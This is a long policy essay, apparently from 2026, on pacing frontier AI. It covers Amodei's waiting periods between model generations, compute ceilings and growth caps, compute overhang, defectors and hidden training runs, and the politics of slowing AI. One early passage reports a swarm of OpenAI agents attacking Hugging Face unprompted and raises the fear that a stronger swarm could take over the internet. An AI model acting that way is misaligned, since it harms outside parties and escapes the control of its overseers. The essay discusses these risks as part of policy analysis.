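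A capability score would have ranked GPT-4.5 and o3 correctly, and it would count gains from better algorithms and later training. But Kaplan's proposal also lacks numbers, since he hasn't said what scores would require a company to stop. The index would need new benchmarks as models reached top scores on the old ones, which is one reason Pachocki prefers perplexity.

The broad score would also be available later than perplexity, so a company would learn that a model had crossed the limit only after finishing it. By then, the model might already be able to help build its successor. Partly for this reason, Kaplan also supports a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for companies to wait before using a new model in AI research.

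## Amodei's waiting periods between model generations

Amodei wants developers to wait before using each new frontier model to help build the next one. The rule doesn't require specifying an amount of compute. It limits how often developers can use one model to improve its successor, so it matters most when AI does much of the research.

### Why slow down now and not in 2023

In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers could have done little with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Amodei compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about how training goes wrong. An extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could therefore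 greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment.

Amodei gave two reasons for urgency. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build new models. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

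The essay proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

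### The proposed law and Anthropic's own wait

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's proposed speed limit, which would apply to any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, nobody could use that model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to distinguish ordinary uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, from a future in which models build their own successors without any human understanding of the process.

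Anthropic's own waiting period, which the company calls an experiment, is 14 days for each model that advances the frontier. Safety and security researchers can use the new model immediately, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Researchers can also keep using older models to work on the next one.

Anthropic has separately delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security work by then. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one prompted the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company is using the time to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*,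 reports that more than 100 technical staff are also moving to safety and security work, including several senior leaders of capabilities research. This could also slow capabilities research.

### Why a fixed wait matters more as research speeds up

Suppose a company takes T days to build each generation, then does no capabilities research during a wait of w days. Each generation now takes T + w days, so progress falls to the following fraction of its earlier speed:

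speed with the wait = T / (T + w)

| Time to build a generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| 3 months | 87% | 60% | 50% |
| 1 month | 68% | 33% | 25% |
| 1 week | 33% | 10% | 7% |

A 14-day wait would barely slow a company that needs six months for a generation, but a company that needs a week would slow to a third of its speed. However fast research becomes, a company that observes the full wait can complete at most 26 generations a year if the wait is 14 days, or four if it is 90 days. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. Like the AI Futures Project's rule requiring nine-month-old models, Amodei's rule causes most of its delay late, when AI is doing more of the research.

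### Research continues with the previous model

The formula overstates the delay, because researchers can use the previous model while the new one waits. If the new model would make research m times as fast as the previous one did, the delay in each generation is only:

delay = w × (1 − 1/m)

If m, the speedup from one model generation to the next, is 2, a 90-day wait delays progress by 45 days and a 14-day wait by seven. METR found that AI assistance had made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, but that figure reflects all the AI the company uses, and the gain from one generation to the next is probably smaller. If m is 1.25, the 90-day wait delays progress by 18 days and the 14-day wait by about three.

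Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect over several generations. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These figures are medians of wide ranges, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model.

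In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Their results agree well with Lifland's, but this is weak confirmation because both depend on the same assumptions about how AI speeds up research.

Gould and Bostock estimate that the 60-day rule would gain only about four months, because research would continue during the waits. A simpler calculation, which assumes no progress during the waits, gives a longer delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that six more generations would lead to an AI that Anthropic could no longer control. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18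 months, which is about the low end of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted.

The pretraining delay has an even smaller effect on capabilities. Lifland's median estimate is that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks the model behind that estimate slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because the company can keep improving its methods and adding chips during the six-week delay. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, a run that starts six weeks later can use 37% more effective compute. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make the AI model harder to steal.

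### Fewer and larger steps

A waiting period between model generations limits how often a company can start using a better model in its research, but not how much better each model is. A company could therefore build fewer generations and make each one a larger advance.

The table shows the incentive under a 90-day wait. The calculation assumes that effective compute grows 15-fold in a year of uninterrupted work and, for simplicity, that it does not grow during the wait.

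| Time to build a generation | Gain in effective compute per generation | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 times | 3.9 times |
| 6 months | 3.9 times | 6.1 times |
| 12 months | 15 times | 8.8 times |

The company with yearly generations makes the fastest progress because it spends the least time waiting. But it also gives safety researchers the hardest task, since they have the same 90 days to study a model that differs much more from anything they have tested before. The incentive to space out generations weakens as AI takes over more of the research, because a company that trains a new model only once a year has to do most of its research with an old model. It may also lose customers to companies that update their models more often.

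Companies could also release many small updates, none of them "significantly" better than the last, to avoid the wait. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small gains add up. Each version's wait would start when the company files a digital fingerprint of that version's weights with an auditor, which would also settle the start date for a model that the company keeps updating.

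Under annawang's proposal, companies could keep training a version while they waited. Blocking all further training would be stricter, but companies would have reason to submit fewer versions for testing. They would also accumulate better methods they could apply all at once when training resumed.

A growth cap would limit how much training compute could increase from one model to the next. If the cap were 58% a year, a company that trained one new model a year could use at most 58% more compute for each model than for the last. If it trained two a year, it could use about 26% more each time, so training more often would not get it around the cap. Better methods would still add to the improvement between models, but if efficiency tripled each year, effective compute would grow 4.7-fold a year instead of 15-fold.

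The cap would slow progress even while AI contributes little to research, when a waiting period would do almost nothing. A waiting period would help most against runaway progress from software alone, which the model by Whitfill and colleagues excludes, so the two rules could work well together.

A waiting period could also be combined with a cap on the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, November 2026) judges such a cap to be about as good as a delay in using new models, or slightly better. Ignoring politics, it favors using both, because the cap slows companies immediately and the delay keeps slowing them later. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of recursive self-improvement by a year. That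 is more than twice the delay Lifland expects from the proposed legal waiting period, though the AI Futures Project published both estimates and promotes the cap.

### Blocking models until safeguards improve

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes two forms that Amodei's fifth principle, pacing the frontier, could take. The government could limit the compute that companies use for AI research and development, or it could block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds until safety and security improved to match. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their models safer.

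The block is a conditional limit, like the one OpenAI's Pachocki proposed for perplexity, but the government would enforce it. Amodei suggests Congress could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is necessary.

Lifland prefers limits on research compute. He supports giving the government the power to block dangerous models, but thinks contested judgments will be hard to avoid because the science of risk assessment is still poor. An advantage of a fixed wait is that auditors wouldn't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, though they would have to decide whether a model was significantly more capable and check how the company used it.

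### Should a leading company set the pace?

The most obvious criticism is that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants the law to require. In a passage quoted in Reece (2026), *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei acknowledges the difference but replies that even 14 days would prevent the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next, and would give people more time to study the new model. Anthropic may also lengthen the wait. The reply is fair if generations come to take weeks, but while they take months, a 14-day wait does very little.

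Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid this, whatever its competitors do. Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also calls the six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

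In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether Amodei should be setting the terms at all. Writing in September, he accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and hadn't delayed its stock market listing. He argued that Amodei's proposals all benefited Anthropic, partly because they would require competitors to adopt tests the company already used. He also doubted that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because if they earned a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn, they would eventually apply for jobs there.

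The waiting period is harder to describe as favoring Anthropic. The voluntary version restricts only Anthropic. The effect of the legal version depends on what "significantly greater capabilities" means. If regulators compare a new model with the best in the industry, the leader has to wait and a company catching up may not. If they compare it with the company's own previous model, everyone waits and the leader can more easily stay ahead. Karpf's worry therefore applies mainly to the definitions, and a company that helps write them could choose the reading that suits it.

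In his second essay, Amodei answers part of Karpf's point about evaluators by calling for a law that would make them compulsory and let the government block training. He also accepts that leading the race speeds up the whole field, but argues that a leader has more influence when it shows competitors that responsible practices are possible, a strategy he calls the Race to the Top.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this is a bad trade. Competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices, but its speed also leads them to race, and Mowshowitz considers even the best of those practices "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that the strategy works to some extent from second place. Mowshowitz does agree with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter rules than the federal government, that companies should remain liable for harm, and that the United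 States has enough of a lead over China to take reasonable precautions.

Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If that is true, an extra two or three months to study each model could be very useful. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk that small, far longer than the American lead over China. If Lifland is right, even the 90-day wait would be much too short without an international agreement.

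## What happens when a limit ends or is broken

Companies can keep buying chips while a limit keeps their training runs small. If the stock of chips grows for years, the first run after the limit ends can be far larger than the last run under it. Researchers call this gap a compute overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post by Zach Stein-Perlman, measures it by how many orders of magnitude developers could quickly scale up their training runs if the rules allowed it.

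An overhang does no harm while the limit holds and nobody evades it. It becomes dangerous if the limit ends suddenly and developers can quickly catch up to where they would have been without it. They might then rush through the stage just before AI becomes very dangerous, when Stein-Perlman thinks extra time is most valuable for safety.

### Four years under a limit

Let s be the factor by which the compute available for one run grows each year, and g the factor by which the limit grows. If the limit starts at the size of the largest possible run, then after n years:

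first unrestricted run / last permitted run = (s / g)^n

With s = 4.5, the gap after four years is about 410-fold under a fixed ceiling and about 65-fold under a growth cap of 58% a year. The table also assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year.

| Design | Growth in effective compute over four years | Jump when the limit ends | Jump in years of unrestricted progress |
|---|---|---|---|
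| Falling ceiling, divided by 3 each year | none | 33,000 times | 4.0 |
| Fixed ceiling | 81 times | 410 times | 2.3 |
| Growth cap of 58% a year | 510 times | 65 times | 1.6 |
| No limit | 33,000 times | none | 0 |

If companies buy the same chips in every case, training compute eventually reaches the same level under all four designs. The designs differ in how much of the increase is gradual and how much comes in one jump when the limit ends or is broken. The limit that holds AI back most also leaves the largest jump.

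The jump could be larger than in the table. Developers may know of methods they couldn't use under the limit, because a treaty banned them or they help only in large runs. If such methods tripled the efficiency of a very large run, the jump after a fixed ceiling would be about 1,230-fold. A government could also pool several companies' chips. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites an estimate that a single company owns 10% to 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that a national project could speed up compute scaling by two years, which at 4.5-fold growth a year would multiply the jump by about another 20.

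On the other hand, developers would have no practice with runs of that size. If the ceiling was 10^26 FLOP, the largest permitted run would take six months on about 16,000 H100s. A run 410 times as large would need 6.5 million H100s for the same time, and the developer would have to take many of them away from its customers. Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10^28 FLOP to go better if the developer completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. Developers would therefore probably catch up in several steps, though much faster than if they had to wait for new chips.

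### Whether companies would keep buying chips

The 410-fold figure assumes that companies keep buying chips as fast as before, even though they can't use them for larger training runs. AI Impacts doubts this in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for Google's TPUs, so a limit on AI should also slow progress in chips. Investors would expect less from the industry and move their money elsewhere, and students would choose other careers.

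If the limit cuts investment so much that available compute grows only 40% a year, then after four years the available compute would be only 3.8 times a fixed ceiling, a gap equal to about six months of unrestricted progress. A 58% growth cap would stop constraining developers, because they wouldn't have enough chips to reach it. A ceiling is more likely than a growth cap to cause this slump, since companies under a growth cap would need new chips every year to keep up with the rising limit.

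No government has capped training compute, so nobody has observed how investment responds to a cap. But much of that investment depends on customers rather than on the largest training run. For example, a Claude Opus 4 run seems to take only a small part of Anthropic's compute budget. The company could still sell the models it was allowed to train under a ceiling.

Companies have also planned purchases years ahead. Anthropic has agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, which the companies intend to have running in 2027, according to *Anthropic OpenAI Fight for Compute*. The Information reports that the data-centre developer Nscale expects to have 2 gigawatts running in West Virginia by mid-2028 and plans about 8 gigawatts by 2031. A gigawatt of Nvidia servers costs more than $50 billion, so the full plan would cost over $400 billion. Nscale could drop the later stages if a limit made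 them unprofitable, but buyers would find it harder to cancel orders for chips due within a year.

A middle case therefore seems more plausible than either extreme. In such a case, available compute might grow 4.5-fold a year for two years, while companies received what they had already ordered, and then 1.4-fold a year for two more. After those four years, the gap between available compute and the limit would be about 40-fold under a fixed ceiling and about 6-fold under the growth cap.

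### A limit that keeps pace with hardware

One reader of Nardo's 2023 proposal argued that the limit should rise slightly faster than Moore's law, the tendency of chips to double in capacity about every two years. AI compute was growing unusually fast because AI was moving from a small share of the world's computing to a much larger one. After that shift, it could grow only as fast as computing in general. A limit that rose no faster than hardware would indefinitely preserve the gap between the compute allowed and the compute available, and someone could exploit that gap to build a system far ahead of everyone else's. The reader preferred to slow the shift and close the gap gradually.

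Nardo's target, a doubling every 18 months, barely meets this condition. It grows 0.05 orders of magnitude a year faster than Moore's law, so closing a tenfold gap would take about 20 years.

Moore's law also leaves out the number of chips that companies buy. If the computing power of AI chips sold kept growing about 150% a year, a limit rising 58% a year would fall further behind every year. A limit that kept pace would slow developers much less.

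Another reader replied that regulators should try to manage an overhang instead of ruling out every policy that creates one. The reader thought that transformative AI might not need much more compute than developers were already using, and that stopping defectors from exploiting spare chips would be easier than solving alignment in a very short time. This argument is strongest for people who expect dangerous AI soon, because a limit that rises as fast as hardware improves would give them little extra time. But it depends on governments keeping control of the chips until alignment is solved.

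### The historical record

AI Impacts examined several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies, looking for cases where an outside event paused progress and better inputs then produced rapid catch-up growth. The closest match was the land speed record. It stalled in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and engineers spent the following years developing jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very fast for two years, although they didn't quite return to the old trend.

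Prohibition doesn't seem to have produced an overhang, although it looked like another promising case because industrial methods improved while alcohol was illegal in the United States. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in the cost of alcohol. In the comments on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, the author added figures on warships, which seemed to show an overhang for the US navy between the world wars, and perhaps for Italy's, but not for the other great powers. The effect of the naval treaties is hard to separate from that of the approaching war, which would have led countries to build ships anyway.

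This history is a good reason not to expect a sudden jump by default. It is weaker evidence that one can't happen, because few technologies depend on an input that grows several-fold a year. Record-breaking cars also had little funding, whereas AI companies would have strong commercial reasons to use their chips.

AI Impacts also argues that governments rarely lift bans completely. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily stopped experiments with recombinant DNA. A conference the next year replaced the ban with strict guidelines, and the rules are still stricter than they were before 1974. When a ban comes up for renewal, the coalition that won it usually still exists, and the industry that opposes it may have become poorer.

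That pattern may hold for domestic safety rules, but other limits have ended abruptly. The American chip-rationing rule lasted about four months. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Stein-Perlman adds that a ceiling could expire on a set date, be struck down in court or end after a foreign breakthrough alarms the government. AI companies that kept selling their existing models would still have money to lobby against the ceiling.

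### Whether a jump could be worse than no limit

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* warns against assuming that an overhang cancels the benefit of a delay. The delay is the direct effect of a limit, and the overhang is a side effect. The overhang would outweigh the delay only if the rebound were so fast that alignment researchers ended up further behind at the same level of AI capability than they would have been without the limit.

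In the comments on *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, one reader supposed that Nvidia released three new generations of chips during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last. The same money would then buy 64 times as much computing. This is very optimistic, since Moore's law gives a factor of only 2.8 over three years. But a large gap could open even without falling prices if companies bought more chips.

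*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a model based on an example from the AI Futures Project, in which a laboratory working at full speed goes from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Compute grows fourfold a year, and research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so a laboratory that pauses for a year at the start resumes at twice the speed. Under these assumptions, the work then takes about 11 months instead of 18, and the one-year pause delays the final milestone by only about five months.

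In this model, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. Part of the danger comes from each month that a powerful AI exists, so it is safer for the laboratory to wait while its AI is weak and then move quickly through the dangerous levels. A pause that starts later than about 13 months into development raises the risk, because the laboratory spends the year with a more dangerous AI.

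The favourable result depends on an assumption about the other source of danger, the advance to stronger models. Gan assumes that moving twice as fast doubles this danger per month but halves its duration, so the total stays the same. If hurried developers make disproportionately more mistakes, catching up could add risk. Nobody has measured whether they do, and the inputs to Gan's model are judgments rather than data.

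### Fewer chips or a slower release

Limiting chip production along with training is the most direct way to prevent an overhang. If the stock of chips stops growing when a fixed ceiling starts, no gap opens between the largest legal training run and the largest run the chips can support. After the limit ends, companies have to build data centres and obtain chips before they can train much larger models, which gives governments time to react. A falling ceiling still leaves a gap because the existing chips remain. If the ceiling falls by a factor of 3 each year, after four years those chips can support a run 81 times the legal size.

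Stein-Perlman suggests a ceiling that rises gradually instead of ending all at once. Suppose available compute has reached 40 times the limit and is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the government raises the limit tenfold a year, the limit catches up in about 2.7 years. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows 30-fold a year during the release, about twice as fast as in the unrestricted example. So even a gradual release can bring unusually rapid progress. Under Pachocki's series of conditional limits, each jump would similarly stop at the next limit. But these plans help only if the government chooses how the limit ends, and a court ruling or a broken treaty might leave no time for a gradual release.

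In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson argues for restricting chips. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the stock of compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while the deal holds back software. The project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes runaway AI progress about five times as fast. Progress that would have taken a year could therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and a day or less if it collapsed in 2040. A defector could also immediately use published algorithms that the deal had banned as too dangerous.

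How much this matters depends on the danger without a deal. If runaway progress would almost certainly have killed everyone anyway, making it faster changes little. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented runaway progress, the deal could create a new danger. Davidson would freeze hardware first and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. If that went badly, governments could add chips later, but they would find it very hard to give up valuable data centres that already existed.

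In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable alternative. He still prefers adding chips, partly to keep progress reversible and partly because new kinds of AI may break existing alignment methods more often than larger versions of familiar ones would. Extra compute would also let developers use safer methods that are, say, ten times less efficient. The disagreement is partly about whether a deal is more likely to fail through a sudden collapse or a gradual loss of control over new methods.

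### Destroying the new chips

Plan A's remedy is to destroy the data centres countries built during the deal. New chips would need regular codes from the rival country to keep working. The new data centres could also be in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each side could seize or destroy its rival's without attacking the rival's homeland. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) earlier proposed a broader form of deterrence, in which countries would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI.

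Davidson has three doubts about this remedy. Inspectors might need days to detect a violation, by which time the defector could have made decisive progress and copied its models elsewhere. Destroying the chips might also take days. Most importantly, governments might decide not to destroy them. Fear of retaliation, which discourages countries from starting a nuclear war, would here discourage them from punishing the violation, because the defector would destroy their data centres in return. They would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots built under the deal, which by then might make up most of the economy, or the defector could quickly rebuild.

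China would have another reason to hesitate. In Plan A's 2040, it has more than half as much compute as the United States, and destroying everything built under the deal would reduce that to about a tenth.

Kokotajlo replies that destruction should be costly, so that governments use it only against something worse, not in a trade dispute. If they refuse to act, they probably consider the danger fairly small, and the world has at least gained several years of slower progress. This is reassuring only if they judge the danger well, and Kokotajlo's greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could wreck both economies.

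The AI Futures Project considers this mechanism less important for a limit that the US adopts without China, because such a limit would probably last only about a year. If available compute grows 4.5-fold in that year, a fixed ceiling would leave at most a 4.5-fold gap between the compute allowed and the compute available.

### What a defector would gain

A defector could openly switch declared chips to a huge training run, or train a model on hidden chips. The open route uses the whole overhang, but rivals with similar chips could soon follow. A secret run might keep the defector ahead for longer, but would have much less compute.

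*Additional Research for Plan A* estimates that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute at the start of a deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A member of Kokotajlo's team wrote under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that a hidden project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal. The table assumes that the hidden project's largest run would also be one-thirtieth the size of the largest run before the deal. MIRI's ceiling starts far below existing runs, so its row uses Grok 4 for comparison.

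| Limit | Open run with all available chips | Secret run |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's ceiling, first day | 500 times the limit | 17 times the limit |
| Ceiling divided by 3 each year, after four years | 33,000 times the limit | 2.7 times the limit |
| Fixed ceiling, after four years | 410 times the limit | 1/30 of the limit |
| Growth cap of 58% a year, after four years | 65 times the limit | 1/190 of the limit |

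If the fixed ceiling starts at the size of the largest existing run, the hidden project gains nothing from extra training compute, because anyone can legally train a larger model. A falling ceiling loses this advantage once it drops below the size of the hidden run, which takes about three years if the ceiling falls by a factor of 3 each year and less than two if it falls by a factor of 6.

The last column may understate the threat. A hidden project could give one run all its chips for a year or more, while companies divide theirs among customers, experiments and several models. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* also noted that GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run. A cluster that trained such a model could then run more than a thousand copies of it, and some might help with further research if the model were capable enough.

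Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people who fear small secret projects should fear an unrestricted race even more. If a hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could probably do it in a few months with all their compute. This is a good argument for some limit, but it doesn't make a very low limit easier to enforce. Kokotajlo also thinks that legal projects can stay ahead of a secret one if they keep advancing, but that they shouldn't advance too fast, because the secret project would probably be stealing much of its progress from them.

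## Whether slower growth keeps more support than a stop

A limit can cause a sudden jump only once it ends, so a government choosing a design also has to guess how long people will put up with it. Supporters of growth caps argue that a limit that allows some growth burdens developers, investors and users less than a stop does, so more of them accept it and it lasts longer.

This goodwill argument covers both adopting a limit and keeping it, but a limit that is easy to adopt may not last. A mild limit could pass easily and then collapse when a foreign rival catches up, while an unpopular ban could last for decades because its opponents lack the votes to repeal it.

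### How much a growth cap spares people

In polls and in Congress, a "stop" usually means a ban on more capable models. A fixed ceiling on training compute is milder, because developers can keep improving their models with better algorithms. The table shows how far users' models would lag behind the ones they would otherwise have had. The figures are based on training compute growing fivefold a year without a limit and algorithmic efficiency tripling each year.

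| Design | Delay after one year | Delay after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth cap of 58% a year | 5 months | 2.1 years |
| Fixed ceiling | 7 months | 3.0 years |
| Falling ceiling, divided by 3 each year | 12 months | 5.0 years |

After the first year, users under the growth cap are two months ahead of users under the fixed ceiling, and few would notice. If support depends on users, the argument that a growth cap keeps more of it is fairly strong when the alternative is a falling ceiling and weak when the alternative is a fixed one. The delay also keeps growing under the cap, so users could still lose patience.

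Companies and their investors may care more about the difference. Under a growth cap, a company can promise that next year's training run will be bigger than this year's, and it has a reason to order more chips. But under a fixed ceiling it can promise only better methods, which are harder to show investors in advance.

### The summer harvest

The 2023 pause letter made an early version of this argument, describing an "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the systems they already had. Nardo wrote that a growth cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year would still allow an "AI Summer Harvest", as the economy adjusted to ChatGPT and GPT-4 and reached a new equilibrium. Supporters compared developers to farmers, who gain nothing by sowing faster than they can harvest, and wanted policymakers and the public to hear about these benefits often.

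The benefits people have yet to get from existing models are a good reason to think that society would lose less from a limit than it seems. But people would get those benefits under a complete stop too. The argument also applies less to developers, because a company that releases a better model takes customers from its rivals even if the economy hasn't absorbed the last one.

The reader who asked Nardo why the limit should rise at all suggested that growth might relieve pressure in the AI industry, let people alive today still see AGI, or make the limit look more reasonable to policymakers. The first and third reasons are the goodwill argument.

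The AI Futures Project's Plan A offers the public economic growth rather than growth in training runs. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group were "not exactly de-growthers". The Semafor columnist wondered whether a hopeful message about prosperity might win more support for a slowdown than fear had. Kokotajlo replied that the group had aimed for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and said he hoped more savvy people would make the plan inspiring.

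### Leicht's three types of pacing

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) gives the fullest account of the politics. Leicht, who writes a newsletter on AI policy, considers a pause a blunder because the world might resume AI development in a worse position than before. Pacing seems different to him because a government could choose the speed, going faster when security is good and slower when institutions can't keep up.

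Leicht thinks pacing could appeal to people who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy. Someone who opposes safety rules for AI companies might still want slower progress because it gives people defending computer systems time to prepare. People who want fast progress might also support pacing, because the outcome they fear most is a government takeover of the industry. Leicht thinks a takeover is most likely if AI suddenly advances so fast that politicians panic, so the companies might accept a small slowdown now to avoid one later.

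He distinguishes three types of pacing:

- Input limits restrict the resources that go into AI development, mainly compute. Fixed ceilings, falling ceilings and growth caps on compute all belong here, as does a limit on the share of compute that a company spends on research.
- Safety gates require developers to meet a safety standard before they go further, as a conditional limit does.
- Speed limits allow only a certain amount of progress at a time. A cap on the growth of capabilities is one example.

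Leicht thinks sustainable pacing would combine all three in sequence. Input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but he considers them fairly easy to game. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving customers. Leicht notes that a cynic could say Meta is better at deploying products than at making breakthroughs anyway, in which case it would be giving up little.

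The other two types would divide companies differently. A safety gate is easy to defend in public, since few people want to argue for releasing a model that failed a safety test. But a company can't know how long a gate will delay it, and a rival may pass first. A speed limit on the most capable models restricts the leading company most, so companies that are behind have reason to support it until they catch up.

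Leicht expects politicians to slow AI at some point whether or not anyone has prepared a good method. Without one, he thinks they might shut down a company or two, ban new models or tell chief executives to stop automating research. He also thinks the American lead is large enough that Congress and the White House might act without a deal with China. On this view, the alternative to a well-designed speed limit is a crude stop adopted in a crisis, which makes the speed limit look more attractive than if the alternative were no limit at all.

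### The case for a stop

A stop is easier to explain than a growth cap and, if it has no exceptions, easier to verify. If all large training runs are illegal, an inspector who finds one has found a violation. Under a growth cap, the inspector also has to count the run's operations and compare the total with that year's limit, and outsiders' estimates are too rough for that comparison. Exceptions make a stop harder to verify, which shrinks this advantage. The MIRI draft would allow some medical and self-driving systems above its ceiling, so inspectors would have to judge what each system was for.

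A growth cap also encourages companies to bargain over the rate. Suppose they persuade a government to allow 100% growth a year instead of 58%. The largest legal run would be only 27% larger than under the original cap after one year, but more than three times as large after five. Each company can present its request as a small correction, which would be harder to do under a stop.

However, people bargain over stops as well. A six-month pause lapses unless renewed, and a conditional one leads to arguments about whether developers have met the condition. A growth cap with a published schedule to 2050 needs no renewal. The amount of bargaining therefore depends less on whether the limit rises than on what happens when nobody can agree to change it.

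A falling ceiling has a more serious political problem, because developers who have just adapted to one limit have to shrink their training runs again each year. The ceiling also affects more people as it falls, eventually including university groups and some hobbyists. Opposition would grow while the memory of whatever frightened people into adopting the ceiling faded.

Some supporters of a stop also fear that passing a mild limit would use up the chance to pass a strong one. Politicians who had passed a growth cap could say they had dealt with AI and move on. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) argues that Congress should act before the window closes. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, promises to support serious proposals even when they aren't what the company would have designed. Acting quickly is sensible if the window will reopen, but if it opens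 only once, a weak law could prevent a stronger one.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that governments with enough of it have made efforts on the necessary scale before. This is a reason to expect more than one chance to restrain AI development. Another serious accident might lead legislators to reopen a question they thought they had settled. An existing growth cap could then help, because officials would already have records of training runs and experience in checking them.

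### What AI companies' staff have signed

On July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories, all at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Amodei was among them. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day.

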